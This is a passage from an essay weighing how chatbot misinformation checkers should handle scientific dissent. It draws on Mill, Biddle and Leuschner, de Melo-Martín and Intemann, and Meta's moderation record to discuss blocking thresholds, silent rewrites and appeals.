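The cost rule leaves this out because it treats each statement separately. Suppose C1 is 1 and C2 is 9, so blocking is justified when the probability that a statement is wrong exceeds 10%. Suppose also that the entry behind the flag would cause 10,000 more wrong verdicts, each with a cost of 1, and that letting a true challenge through has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the entry fixed. Blocking a true challenge then has an additional expected cost of 10, which raises C1 to 11 and the threshold to 55%. This extra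 cost could be considerable when a researcher objects to a guideline, but it is close to zero when a chatbot gets a dose of methotrexate wrong, because nobody is arguing for that dose.

Mill also accepted limits. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Meta's requirement of imminent physical harm loosely resembles this idea. It is hard to apply to a claim about vaccines, which reaches both people who are merely curious and people who are about to decide whether to get vaccinated.

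The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015) argue that some dissent damages science itself. They had climate research in mind, where scientists have spent years answering baseless objections and some have grown afraid to state their findings as strongly as the evidence allows. On this view, dissent can also silence people. Biddle and Leuschner propose that dissent from a hypothesis is likely to be harmful when four conditions hold together:

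- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
- It shifts risk from producers, such as oil companies, to the public.
- Different people bear the producers' risks and the public's.

These conditions fit climate change well but vaccines badly. Andrew Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine broke scientific standards and had severe consequences. But it warned the public about a manufacturer's product, so it did not shift risk from producers to the public as the conditions require. This doesn't refute the test, which is meant to identify only some harmful dissent, but a medical checker that relied on it would miss one of the clearest cases.

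Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), reply that no reliable test separates harmful dissent from the useful kind. Motives are hard to establish, and a company with a selfish motive may still raise a good objection. Scientists disagree about which standards a study must meet. They also disagree about how much risk the public should accept, which is a question of values. People who use an unreliable test will label some sound critics as harmful and discourage others from speaking. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather have scientists give the public good reasons to trust them, and have policymakers argue openly about values instead of treating every dispute as one about facts.

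Biddle and Leuschner's argument seems right about a disagreement like the one over the Great Barrington Declaration, where each side thought the other was exposing the wrong people to risk. It is less persuasive about fraud. Investigators showed that Wakefield's paper was dishonest by examining patient records, without having to settle any question of values, but that took years of work. A checker has only a sentence and a matching entry. It can't examine the data behind a claim or find out who paid for it or why someone made it, so it couldn't apply Biddle and Leuschner's test even if the test were perfect.

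### From people's posts to a model's answers

Facebook takes away a doctor's chance to speak when it removes the doctor's post, but a developer that blocks a chatbot's answer restricts only what its own product writes, and nobody's career suffers. Arguments from a speaker's right to free expression therefore apply poorly to blocked chatbot answers. They apply more directly when the model is helping a person write. For example, a doctor who wants help with a letter against cloth masks loses that help if the checker flags every draft.

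Mill's argument applies better here because he was mostly concerned with the audience. He thought that silencing an opinion robs those who reject it even more than those who hold it. A patient who asks about graded exercise and gets only one guideline's position is in much the same situation, whether a moderator or a checker removed the other position.

People usually notice when a platform removes their post. Several of the doctors whom Shir-Raz and colleagues interviewed were notified that they had broken the rules, and then complained in public or moved to other sites. Shir-Raz and colleagues add that censorship can backfire by drawing attention to the censored claim and winning sympathy for its author. This puts some pressure on platforms to be careful. A chatbot's refusal is also visible, but a rewritten answer looks like any other, so a user who never saw the original doesn't know there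 is anything to complain about.

A checker can also spread one mistake much further than a single moderator can. If 100,000 people ask a chatbot the same question and the checker relies on a stale entry, they may all get the same wrong correction. On social media, someone can reply to a bad post or fact-check, and other readers will see the reply. Chatbot conversations are private, so a user who knows better can't warn the next one. However, a curator who fixes the entry fixes every later answer, and a label can appear before anyone reads the answer, whereas most notes on X appear after people have seen the post.

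Developers have another advantage over platforms because they can add missing evidence to an answer. They can have the model name the source of each position or add the number that puts a death in context, while a moderator can only remove a user's post, label it or leave it alone. This makes blocking an answer harder to justify, because a better one is often easy to produce. But it also tempts developers to change answers without telling users, since nobody will object.

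Appeals are the hardest part of content moderation to carry over to chatbots, because a chatbot's user may not know that a checker exists, let alone which entry it used. Meta's process was poor, but someone whose post was removed at least knew about the removal and could argue against it. The Oversight Board found Facebook's rule on misinformation and imminent harm "inappropriately vague". Users had to piece the policy together from across the company's website, and some of its announcements appeared to contradict its published standards.

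The person best placed to object to a flag is often someone who never sees the conversation, such as a researcher whose trial overturned the entry. An appeal process for a checker would therefore have to let anyone challenge an entry as well as a particular answer. For that to work, the developer would have to publish the entries that lead to flags and say what kind of evidence would change them, much as Jimmy Wales told supporters of energy therapies to get their work into respectable journals.
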